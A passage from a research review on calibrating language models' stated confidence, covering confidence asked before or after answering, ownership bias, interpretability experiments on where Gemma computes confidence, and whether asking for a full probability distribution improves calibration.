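| Open models | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Open models | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Both measures improved in seven of the nine rows, and one improved in each of the other two. Most of the gains are small, and several are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The clear exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where the early confidence was no better than guessing and the late confidence was fairly informative.

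The early and late prompts also differed in content. The early one told the model to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways it might fail, while the late one asked only for a probability. The late confidence also followed a full response, which usually includes working in mathematics. Labeling an emotion is closer to factual recall, where the model writes a short answer and the gains for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slight. Writing "sadness" before the number would therefore probably help less than writing out a solution does.

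According to Kale, getting a model's confidence after it answers costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as getting it before, because the model has to answer first. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a way to train models to state their confidence first, in about ten tokens, which reduces the number of tokens needed to estimate confidence by more than 92%. A company could use this early confidence to send hard questions straight to a stronger model.

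### The same answer from the model or from the user

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the chat attributes it to the model or the user. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options of each question, with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

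The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were in that case, for confidences given as percentages.

| Models and test | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Six open models, MMLU without listed options | 0.165 | 0.148 |
| Six open models, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.101 | 0.080 |
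| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0.112 | 0.087 |

The increase in confidence varied widely between models. On MMLU it was only 0.015 for the larger Llama model but 0.354 for the larger Qwen model. An increase is notable because chat models tend to agree with their users, which would produce the opposite result.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence. The bias may not explain the whole difference, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the first also used more messages.

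The improvement in ECE may also be smaller in ordinary use. Three of the four options for each question are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration in this test. A user normally asks only about the option the model chose. If the model is right 80% of the time and states an average confidence of 0.9, lowering every confidence by 0.18 would make it underconfident.

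A related experiment did use the model's actual choices. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second prompt let the model reconsider, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Some versions of this prompt also included advice from another, fictitious model.

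When Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, received no advice, it had no new information, so its confidence in its first choice should have stayed the same. Its confidence stayed within 0.001 when that answer was hidden, but it was overconfident by 0.210 when the answer was visible. Across all versions, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

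Copying does not explain the whole effect. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model then abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still checking the answer against the question. However, they measured confidence from token probabilities, and a confidence that the model writes as a number may not rise by the same amount.

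### Information and bias

Writing the answer first gives the model something to check, but it can also raise confidence for no good reason. The evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. In Kale's experiment, ECE mostly fell once the model had answered. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found the reverse on hard questions. They gave models ten questions at a time and asked either for the answers and an estimate of how many were right, or only for an estimate of how many the model could answer correctly.

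On expert-level physics, leaving out the answers cut ECE from 65.0% to 16.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 32.2% to 21.1% for GPT-4o. On college biology, where Claude 3 Sonnet was right about 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 7.9% to 17.1%. This looks more like a general drop in confidence than better judgment about each question, which the method can't provide because it yields one estimate for ten questions.

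*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found both effects in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. All eight models judged success more accurately after a task than before it, but the models also became more confident, which left ECE between 9.2% and 35.4%.

If confidence is consistently too high, a user with some labelled examples can lower it afterwards by rescaling. Rescaling doesn't help when the confidence given before the answer is nearly the same for every question, because it leaves the order of the numbers unchanged. When labelled examples are available, it is therefore usually better to start with a confidence given after the answer. Without them, a confidence given before the answer may be safer on hard questions, though it can be too low on easy ones.

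A fresh session may be a compromise because it keeps the answer but hides who gave it. Xiong and colleagues' good results with GPT-4 in a fresh chat are consistent with the idea that the model may not lose much by treating the answer as someone else's. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that capable models could learn to judge other models' answers without access to those models' internal workings, though this required training on graded examples.

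A plausible answer can raise confidence even when its source is hidden. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 100 programming tasks. One agent estimated the chance of success from the task and the existing code. A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated it after seeing the finished change. In one case where the change failed, the first agent had given 45% and named a specific risk, while the second had found the change convincing and given 82%.

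Seeing the work generally did not make the estimates more informative. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences was statistically significant. The second agents were also badly overconfident. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they predicted a 73% success rate on average, when the true rate was 35%.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad changes by almost the same amount (0.11 and 0.12). Rescaling the original estimates instead reduced its ECE much further, to 0.01. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 0.16 on bad changes and 0.08 on good ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The search for bugs may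 have given the model useful information, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

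## What happens inside the model between label and number

We can see from a model's written numbers that its confidence changes once an answer is in the text, but not why. Writing a label might create information that the model then uses to produce the number, or the model might work out its confidence from scratch when asked for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both accounts by altering the calculations inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

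### Altering one token at a time

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B. At each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer updates. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation of a token just after an answer can therefore reflect the question and the answer, but not a request for confidence that comes later.

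The main prompt in these experiments contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to rate confidence using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its class. If the model computes confidence only on request, nothing at the line break should specifically control the rating. If it evaluates an answer as soon as the answer is complete, the evaluation might already be present at the line break.

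Kumaran and colleagues altered the line break's activation in four ways. Steering adds a direction to an activation. They took 25 answers with very high confidence and 25 with very low confidence, and computed

v = mean activation (high) − mean activation (low)

new activation = old activation + α · v

Adding v should raise the rating, and subtracting v should lower it. All 50 answers were correct, so v could not simply separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

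Patching tests whether a single activation is enough to bring a rating back. The researchers first overwrote the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one token and one layer, and measured

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Noising leaves the answer intact and replaces one activation with an average to test whether the rating depends on that activation. Swapping replaces the activation with one from a different question and answer.

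| Intervention | Effect at the line break | Effect one token later |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moves the rating up or down, most at layers 21–25 | None |
| Patching | Restores 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | None (−1.4%) |
| Noising | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | None |
| Swapping | Moves the rating towards the other answer's, most at layer 26 | None |

The last column is the main control. If any disturbance near the answer could upset the rating, altering the next token should have upset it too. Swapping had a second control. Exchanging activations between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect than exchanging them between a confident answer and a doubtful one. The line break therefore carries some information about confidence, not only about the content of the answer.

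The interventions also worked at the final colon, but at later layers. Steering there worked best at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with the information reaching the line break first and then the colon.

The effects at the line break were partial. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back only to about 0.27. Kumaran and colleagues note that the overwritten answer was still affecting every other token and layer, and that other mechanisms may contribute.

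The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, so the model's state at the line break may differ from its state just after it writes an answer in an ordinary reply.

### The route from answer to number

Attention blocking stops one token from receiving information from another. Kumaran and colleagues applied it to a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The information apparently moves from the answer to the line break, then several layers later to the colon.

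The results were less clear with the longer prompt. Blocking the direct link from line break to colon had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them could pass the information along. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from accessing the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break access it, 40% changed, which suggests that the line break relays an important part of the information but not all of it.

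The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had less effect in that model. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, swapping produced a trend that was not statistically significant.

Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Patching and swapping at the line break affected its ratings, but noising did not. Information about confidence built up during the reasoning and was strongest at the last reasoning token, so the model probably had other copies to use when the one at the line break was missing.

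### What the stored signal contains

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information an activation holds. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight fitted on examples, then adds up the results to make a prediction. A probe can find information that the model never uses. In Gemma, probes could predict confidence from the token after the line break, but altering that token did not change the rating.

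Kumaran and colleagues used probes to test whether stated confidence merely repeats the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their mean and minimum, together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break in layer 40 explained a further 38%. The researchers interpret this additional information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

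But information that explains the rating may not be about correctness, so the additional 38% could include bias. The mean token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the rating did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

When Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched or noised the last token before the answer, the rating did not change. This suggests that the evaluation behind the rating forms only once the answer is present, which matters for staged prompts.

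That result comes from trivia questions with free-text answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on questions with four listed options. Just before the model chose an option, its activation explained 39% of the variance in the confidence it later stated. At the end of the question, before the options were listed, the activation explained almost none. A classification prompt also lists its labels, so it may be more like this case than like free-text trivia.

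Some information about correctness exists even earlier, before the model has generated anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the question alone. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right more accurately than the models' own stated predictions did.

Kale ran probes before and after the answer in five open models. In most layers, the probes were better calibrated after the answer, so answering added information. On factual and logical questions, the best probes had an ECE 0.17 to 0.20 lower than the stated confidence, both before and after the answer. The stated confidence therefore leaves much of the available information unused.

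### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99 in a second message. The researchers took confident wrong answers, replaced each with the correct one, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They then traced which connections inside the model accounted for the difference in confidence.

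A small network, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the model's internal preference for high numbers over low ones. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of the 527,743 possible connections eliminated 75% to 79% of this preference. Largely the same components appeared on different datasets.

A further test on Qwen showed what these components respond to. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers tried four kinds of replacement and measured how far the preference for high numbers fell on average across many questions.

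| Replacement | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | 8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | 7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | 8.68 |

The correct answer reduced confidence about as much as "board game" did. In these cases, the components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model would give, largely regardless of whether it is true.

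This result does not show that stated confidence is insensitive to correctness in general, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected cases in which the truth lowered confidence. In other cases the truth raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The replacement test also covered only one model and one dataset.

Kim and Kang found a related pattern in the confidence scores that models write. A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

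Steering against the components improved calibration considerably. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), which suggests that the stronger correction also erased some useful differences in confidence between answers.

### Correctness or commitment

If the signal is partly confidence in the model's own answer, it may predict what the model will do with the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and had to choose between showing it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The model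 was not told about this choice during the first phase.

Kumaran then compared how well the stated confidence predicted the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged 0.16 in favour of the decision across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, but it was close to zero for token probabilities in models without a reasoning stage.

Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it could predict the model's decision to withhold an answer better than it predicts correctness. For example, if the model withheld every answer below some confidence threshold, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).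 This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. That is reasonable for these multiple-choice questions, because token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidences did.

The activations showed a similar split. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on the position just after the answer, before the model saw the second prompt. A probe at layer 38 predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probes for correctness reached about 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the answer, the best AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after the model answered.

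The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is partly expected, because the model makes the decision itself and its activations probably contain whatever determines it. Whether an answer is true depends on facts the model may not have. The two probes also used almost unrelated directions, which is more telling than the gap. Their cosine similarity was −0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence, with a similarity below 0.04.

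Steering also gave causal evidence. Kumaran isolated the part of the confidence direction in Gemma 4 that did not overlap with token probabilities. Pushing activations along this part towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld only about 15% of its answers.

Stated confidence still carries some information about correctness, as Kumaran stresses. But these results suggest that part of the "richer" evaluation Gemma 3 adds after answering is how ready the model is to keep its answer. That readiness helps a user only to the extent that it is greater when the answer is right.

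### Written and unwritten stages

None of these experiments used a staged prompt, so applying their results to one is an inference. If a model writes "sadness" and then a confidence, it can form and store an evaluation of that label at the tokens after it. This is a reason to have the model write out the early stages. But those tokens may also store an inflated confidence in whatever label the model has just chosen.

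Wang and colleagues' template suppresses the label, so there is no position after it where such an evaluation could form. The Gemma experiments therefore neither directly support that version nor rule it out. The multiple-choice result shows that a model can hold information about its confidence before it writes an answer, at least when the options are in the prompt.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran the closest test of a stage that the model doesn't write out. Their prompt told models to rate their chance of being right from 0 to 100 without printing the number, then answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold and otherwise ask for help. GPT-4o asked for help more often as the threshold rose. Whether it asked for help on a given question also depended on its confidence, measured beforehand from token probabilities.

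A judgment the model doesn't write out can therefore guide its reply, but asking for a rating may have had no effect. GPT-4o's confidence also predicted which questions it declined when the prompt offered that option without asking for a rating. The results were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to choose a new prompt from 20 paraphrases.

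The missing comparison of prompts with and without the early steps could include a third prompt that has the model write out its label. On an open model, researchers could also swap activations just before the first probability to test whether the model forms a judgment when asked for one it doesn't write out, and whether that judgment affects the distribution.

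## From one number to a full distribution

Unlike a request for a single confidence, the last stage of the staged prompt requires the model to name alternatives to its answer and divide a total probability of 1 among all the candidates. Some prompts require only the alternatives, which makes it possible to tell which of the two requirements improves the probabilities.

### One question asked three ways

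*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), first circulated as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, shows a model's replies to the same question under three prompts. The question comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and asks what advertising regulators forbid, with four blanks to fill and nine options, A to I. Under each prompt, the model reasoned in writing and then favoured option I ("unsafe practices, distress, fear, serious").

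| Prompt | Option I | Rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.98 | None | 0.98 |
| Two best guesses | 0.95 | H 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Full distribution | 0.60 | E 0.15, H 0.10, B 0.05, five others 0.02 each | 1.00 |

The second row comes from a top-k prompt, which asks for the k best guesses and a probability for each but doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1. They can total less than 1, because the remainder belongs to the options the model left out. But they can't total 1.30 if only one option is right, because if option I has a 95% chance, option H can have at most 5%.

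The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain what is wrong with such numbers. He treated a probability as the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the answer is right. Someone who bought both bets at the model's prices would spend $1.30 and get back at most $1, so they would always lose money. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a prompt. They ask the model for a price for every answer, require the prices to sum to exactly $1, and repeat the request if the total is different.

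The top-k probabilities have to sum to 1 or less only when the answers exclude each other. Two free-text guesses such as "Paris" and "Paris, France" can both be right, so their probabilities can correctly sum to more than 1.

In its reasoning, the model first graded the options in words, from "strongly correct" for I down to very low confidence for the options that began with "safe practices". It then gave I 0.60 and each of the five weakest options 0.05. The total for all the options came to 1.15, so it cut the five weakest to 0.02 each. This correction left I at 0.60, though the need to leave some probability for the other options may have lowered that number from the start.

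This reasoning also went from a favourite to a rough confidence and then to a full set of numbers, much like the staged prompt, although the instructions didn't specify that order.

One question can't show whether 0.60 is a better number than 0.98, so the case for asking about rivals rests on averages over many.

### More guesses

Tian and colleagues took the idea for their top-k prompts from psychology. People tend to be less overconfident if they consider alternative answers before responding, a technique called "considering the opposite". Tian and colleagues asked five chat models for one, two or four guesses in a single reply and scored the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE on science exam questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA).

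| Model | SciQ, 1 guess | SciQ, 2 | SciQ, 4 | TriviaQA, 1 guess | TriviaQA, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

On SciQ, every model improved with each increase in the number of guesses. On TriviaQA, the errors were already small, and extra guesses made little difference or slightly increased them. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, four guesses beat one for all five models, but the ECE never fell below 0.198.

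Most of this gain seems to come from lower confidence overall rather than better identification of doubtful answers. Temperature scaling alone reduced the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo's single guess on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, close to the 0.051 that four guesses reached with the same scaling. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. On SciQ, moving from one guess to four raised this score slightly for gpt-3.5-turbo (0.744 to 0.763) but lowered it for GPT-4 (0.843 to 0.815) and Claude 2 (0.776 to 0.711). Extra guesses therefore help much less when labelled examples are available for rescaling.

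The reply format also makes the comparison with psychology doubtful. The prompt asks for each guess followed by its probability, with no explanation beforehand, so the model writes its first probability before writing any other guess. A person following the technique would consider the alternatives first. Asking for several guesses may still lower the model's first probability by implying that the first guess could be wrong.

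### Asking for every answer

Wang, Ma and Liu use three prompts that all tell the model to reason step by step, so it can discuss competing answers before it writes any final number. One prompt then asks for an answer and the model's confidence in it, another for the two best guesses with a probability each, and the third for a set of possible answers whose probabilities "must sum to 1.0".

Wang, Ma and Liu tested the prompts on three multiple-choice datasets and two with free-text answers. Of the multiple-choice datasets, MedQA has 1,273 medical exam questions, MedXpertQA has 2,450 much harder ones, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions on subjects from physics to law. Of the free-text datasets, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and they used 1,000 of these without the supporting documents. MedCaseReasoning has medical cases to diagnose, and they kept 644 that GPT-5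 could solve. The main models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 on at most 1,000 questions per dataset to save money.

The table shows averages over the three multiple-choice datasets for GPT-4.1 and for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Measure | One guess | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ECE | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
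| GPT-4.1 | AUROC | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | ECE | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | AUROC | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 53.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Asking for a full distribution roughly halved the ECE of both models with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-4.1's AUROC also rose by 0.11, so its confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. Qwen3-4B's AUROC barely changed. Its confidence mostly fell to a more realistic level, which rescaling could also have achieved.

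The benefit also depends on how hard the questions are, which the averages don't show. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, asking for a full distribution cut its ECE from 0.564 to 0.290. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.045. On MedQA, where GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, its ECE rose slightly, from 0.053 to 0.073, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.029 to 0.096. This is probably because a model that has to divide probability among several answers gives the alternatives too much, even when its top answer should get nearly all of it.

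Asking for a distribution also improved calibration on free-text questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.290 with one guess to 0.170 with a distribution, and on the diagnoses it fell from 0.263 to 0.030. Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.322 on HotpotQA and from 0.612 to 0.340 on the diagnoses, but the model was still badly overconfident. For GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, average ECE over all five datasets fell from 0.154 to 0.104, while accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.9%.

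Since the prompt skips the earlier stages, none of these gains are evidence for asking in stages.

These scores also concern only the largest entry in each distribution. To judge the other entries, Wang, Ma and Liu computed the multi-class Brier score for Qwen3-4B and got 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro and 1.190 on MedXpertQA. A model that gives each of K options the same probability scores

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1) · (1/K)² = 1 − 1/K

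which is below 1 however many options there are. On the hardest dataset, then, Qwen3-4B's full distributions were worse than no information at all, even though the same prompt had reduced its ECE there from 0.808 to 0.472. Anyone who wants to use the smaller entries, for instance to add up the chances of anger and fear, can't rely on a good ECE as proof that they mean much.

### Naming rivals or sharing a total

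Wang, Ma and Liu compared lists of guesses with a full distribution, using Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro. The ECE was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 when the model rated as many guesses as there were options. The distribution prompt gave 0.091. On these questions, naming and rating every rival helped very little unless the ratings had to add up to a fixed total.

They also approached the question from the other side, by deleting the sum-to-1 demand from the distribution prompt and leaving the rest. In a third version they kept the demand out but divided each number by the total afterwards:

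p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

Applied to the advertising question's two guesses, this turns 0.95 and 0.35 into 0.73 and 0.27. The table gives the ECE for each version.

| Model and dataset | Sum to 1 demanded | Demand removed | Removed, then divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.045 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4.1, MedXpertQA | 0.290 | 0.472 | 0.115 |
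| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 0.044 | 0.180 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.239 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.472 | 0.753 | 0.215 |

Removing the requirement of a shared total made calibration worse in five of the six rows, and the exception was again GPT-4.1 on the easy questions. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, from 80.2% to 77.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 70.7% to 68.2% for Qwen3-4B. Without a shared total, a model can give several options the same high rating, which may make the choice between them more arbitrary.

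Dividing by the total gave mixed results. It did worse than the demand on MedQA and MMLU-Pro but far better on MedXpertQA, where the errors are so large that division has the lower average ECE for both models. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that on very hard questions the models give similar ratings to many options, so division makes the probabilities nearly equal and brings the top one closer to the models' low accuracy. This is useful if the only aim is a realistic level of confidence. But division did not help to pick out the right answers, as its AUROC on MedXpertQA was slightly lower than the demand's for both models (0.641 against 0.656 for GPT-4.1).

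*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes DINCo, in which a model generates plausible wrong answers and states its confidence in each one independently. The reasoning is that models accept claims more readily when they have less information about the subject. High confidence in several incompatible answers is a sign of this, and DINCo then uses it to correct the confidence in the original answer. It beat existing methods on short factual questions and on longer factual texts.

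DINCo had the worst average rank among ten methods that Yang, Muandet and colleagues compared on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, they used AUROC, which doesn't measure overconfidence, the main problem DINCo corrects. Their version of DINCo also built the ratings from repeated true-or-false judgments instead of written probabilities.

### When no one can list the answers

No list of possible diagnoses is complete, so a distribution over them can't cover every possibility the way a distribution over six emotions does. The prompt for free-text questions therefore allows fewer than five candidates and requires "None of the above" as an extra entry.

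An entry for "something else" changes what the other numbers mean. Suppose a model's two candidates have a 40% and a 20% chance of being right, with a 40% chance that the answer is something else. If the model can list only the two candidates and the total must be 1, it has to rescale their chances to 0.67 and 0.33. The sum-to-1 requirement normally restrains confidence, but here it inflates it. With the extra entry, the model can write 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

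When Wang, Ma and Liu removed the entry, Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.322 to 0.594, nearly back to the 0.647 it had with a single guess, and its AUROC fell from 0.714 to 0.558. GPT-4.1's ECE rose much less, from 0.170 to 0.211. On the diagnoses, ECE rose less for both models, from 0.340 to 0.408 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.030 to 0.040 for GPT-4.1.

Both models mostly used the "None of the above" entry sensibly. The less confident they were in their main answer on HotpotQA, the more alternatives they listed and the more probability they gave to "None of the above". But that probability dropped sharply in both models when confidence in the main answer was between 0.3 and 0.4. Software that reads such replies needs a rule for when "None of the above" has the highest probability, since users can't act on that answer. Passing the question to a person would be the natural choice.

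### Training and repeated sampling

A distribution might lose its advantage once a model has learned to state its confidence well. Wang, Ma and Liu tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and how closely the stated confidence matched the result. They trained a separate copy of each model for each of the three prompts.

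After training on medical questions, Qwen3-4B's average ECE on the multiple-choice datasets was 0.318 with one guess, 0.261 with two and 0.180 with a distribution. All three had improved, and their ranking was unchanged. The model still did better with the distribution prompt and no training (0.202) than with a single guess after training, both on average and on each of the three datasets.

On free-text questions, the calibration gap between a single guess and a full distribution depended on the dataset. Training on HotpotQA almost closed the gap on that dataset, with an ECE of 0.054 for a single guess and 0.029 for a distribution. When Wang, Ma and Liu tested the same trained models on the diagnoses, the gap was wide again (0.454 against 0.156), and training directly on diagnoses did not close it (0.355 against 0.104). However, the small model Llama-3.2-3B was better calibrated on MedQA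 when trained to give a single guess than when trained to give a distribution (0.100 against 0.125).

The reward depended only on the final answer, but the rest of the distribution also improved slightly. Qwen3-4B's multi-class Brier score fell from 0.452 to 0.435 on MMLU-Pro. On MedXpertQA it fell from 1.190 to 1.124, which is still worse than the score from giving every option equal probability.

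A distribution costs more than a single guess, since the model writes a longer line of reasoning to produce it. A fair comparison should therefore let the cheaper prompts spend the difference on extra samples. Wang, Ma and Liu did this on MMLU-Pro with up to 16 replies per question. They added up the confidences given to each answer across the replies and divided by the total:

conf(a) = Σ (confidences given to a) / Σ (all confidences)

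If three replies are "A, 0.9", "A, 0.6" and "B, 0.5", answer A gets 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. The baseline, a simple vote count, gives it 0.67.

The distribution prompt scored consistently better with relatively few tokens. Weighting votes by single confidences did worse than counting them. This makes sense if nearly every reply gives a confidence such as 0.95, because the weights then add little information to the votes. For two guesses, the ECE varied erratically as the number of replies grew, possibly because the totals differ from one reply to the next.

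### Why mathematics is different

The same prompt clearly hurt results on olympiad mathematics. Wang, Ma and Liu gave Qwen3-4B the text-only problems from OlympiadBench and measured its accuracy and calibration before and after reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy after training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 73.4% | 0.239 | 73.7% | 0.229 |
| Two guesses | 68.4% | 0.281 | 72.9% | 0.201 |
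| Distribution | 67.0% | 0.305 | 74.0% | 0.205 |

Before training, the distribution had the worst accuracy and calibration. Training on 2,359 problems from another mathematics dataset restored the accuracy and reversed the calibration result. The model could evidently do the task in this format but needed training to do it well.

Wang, Ma and Liu attribute the loss to the nature of mathematical reasoning. Someone asked to name Michael Jackson's first album may think of several plausible albums. In a derivation, each step is usually either right or wrong, and the steps lead to one result. Signs of a mistake somewhere in the derivation give the model reason to lower its confidence, but they don't identify the correct answer. To produce a plausible alternative, the model has to solve the problem a second way or guess where it went wrong. If it does neither, all the remaining probability belongs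 under "None of the above", and the distribution contains no more information than a single confidence.

In a separate test, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Probability is Not Enough*) found losses on a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They adapted the three prompts to contest mathematics and ran the model on four sets of competition problems, with 32 replies per problem. The table shows averages across the four sets.

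| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only, no confidence requested | 57.5% | – |
| One guess | 51.5% | 0.402 |
| Two guesses | 44.9% | 0.321 |
| Distribution | 49.1% | 0.324 |

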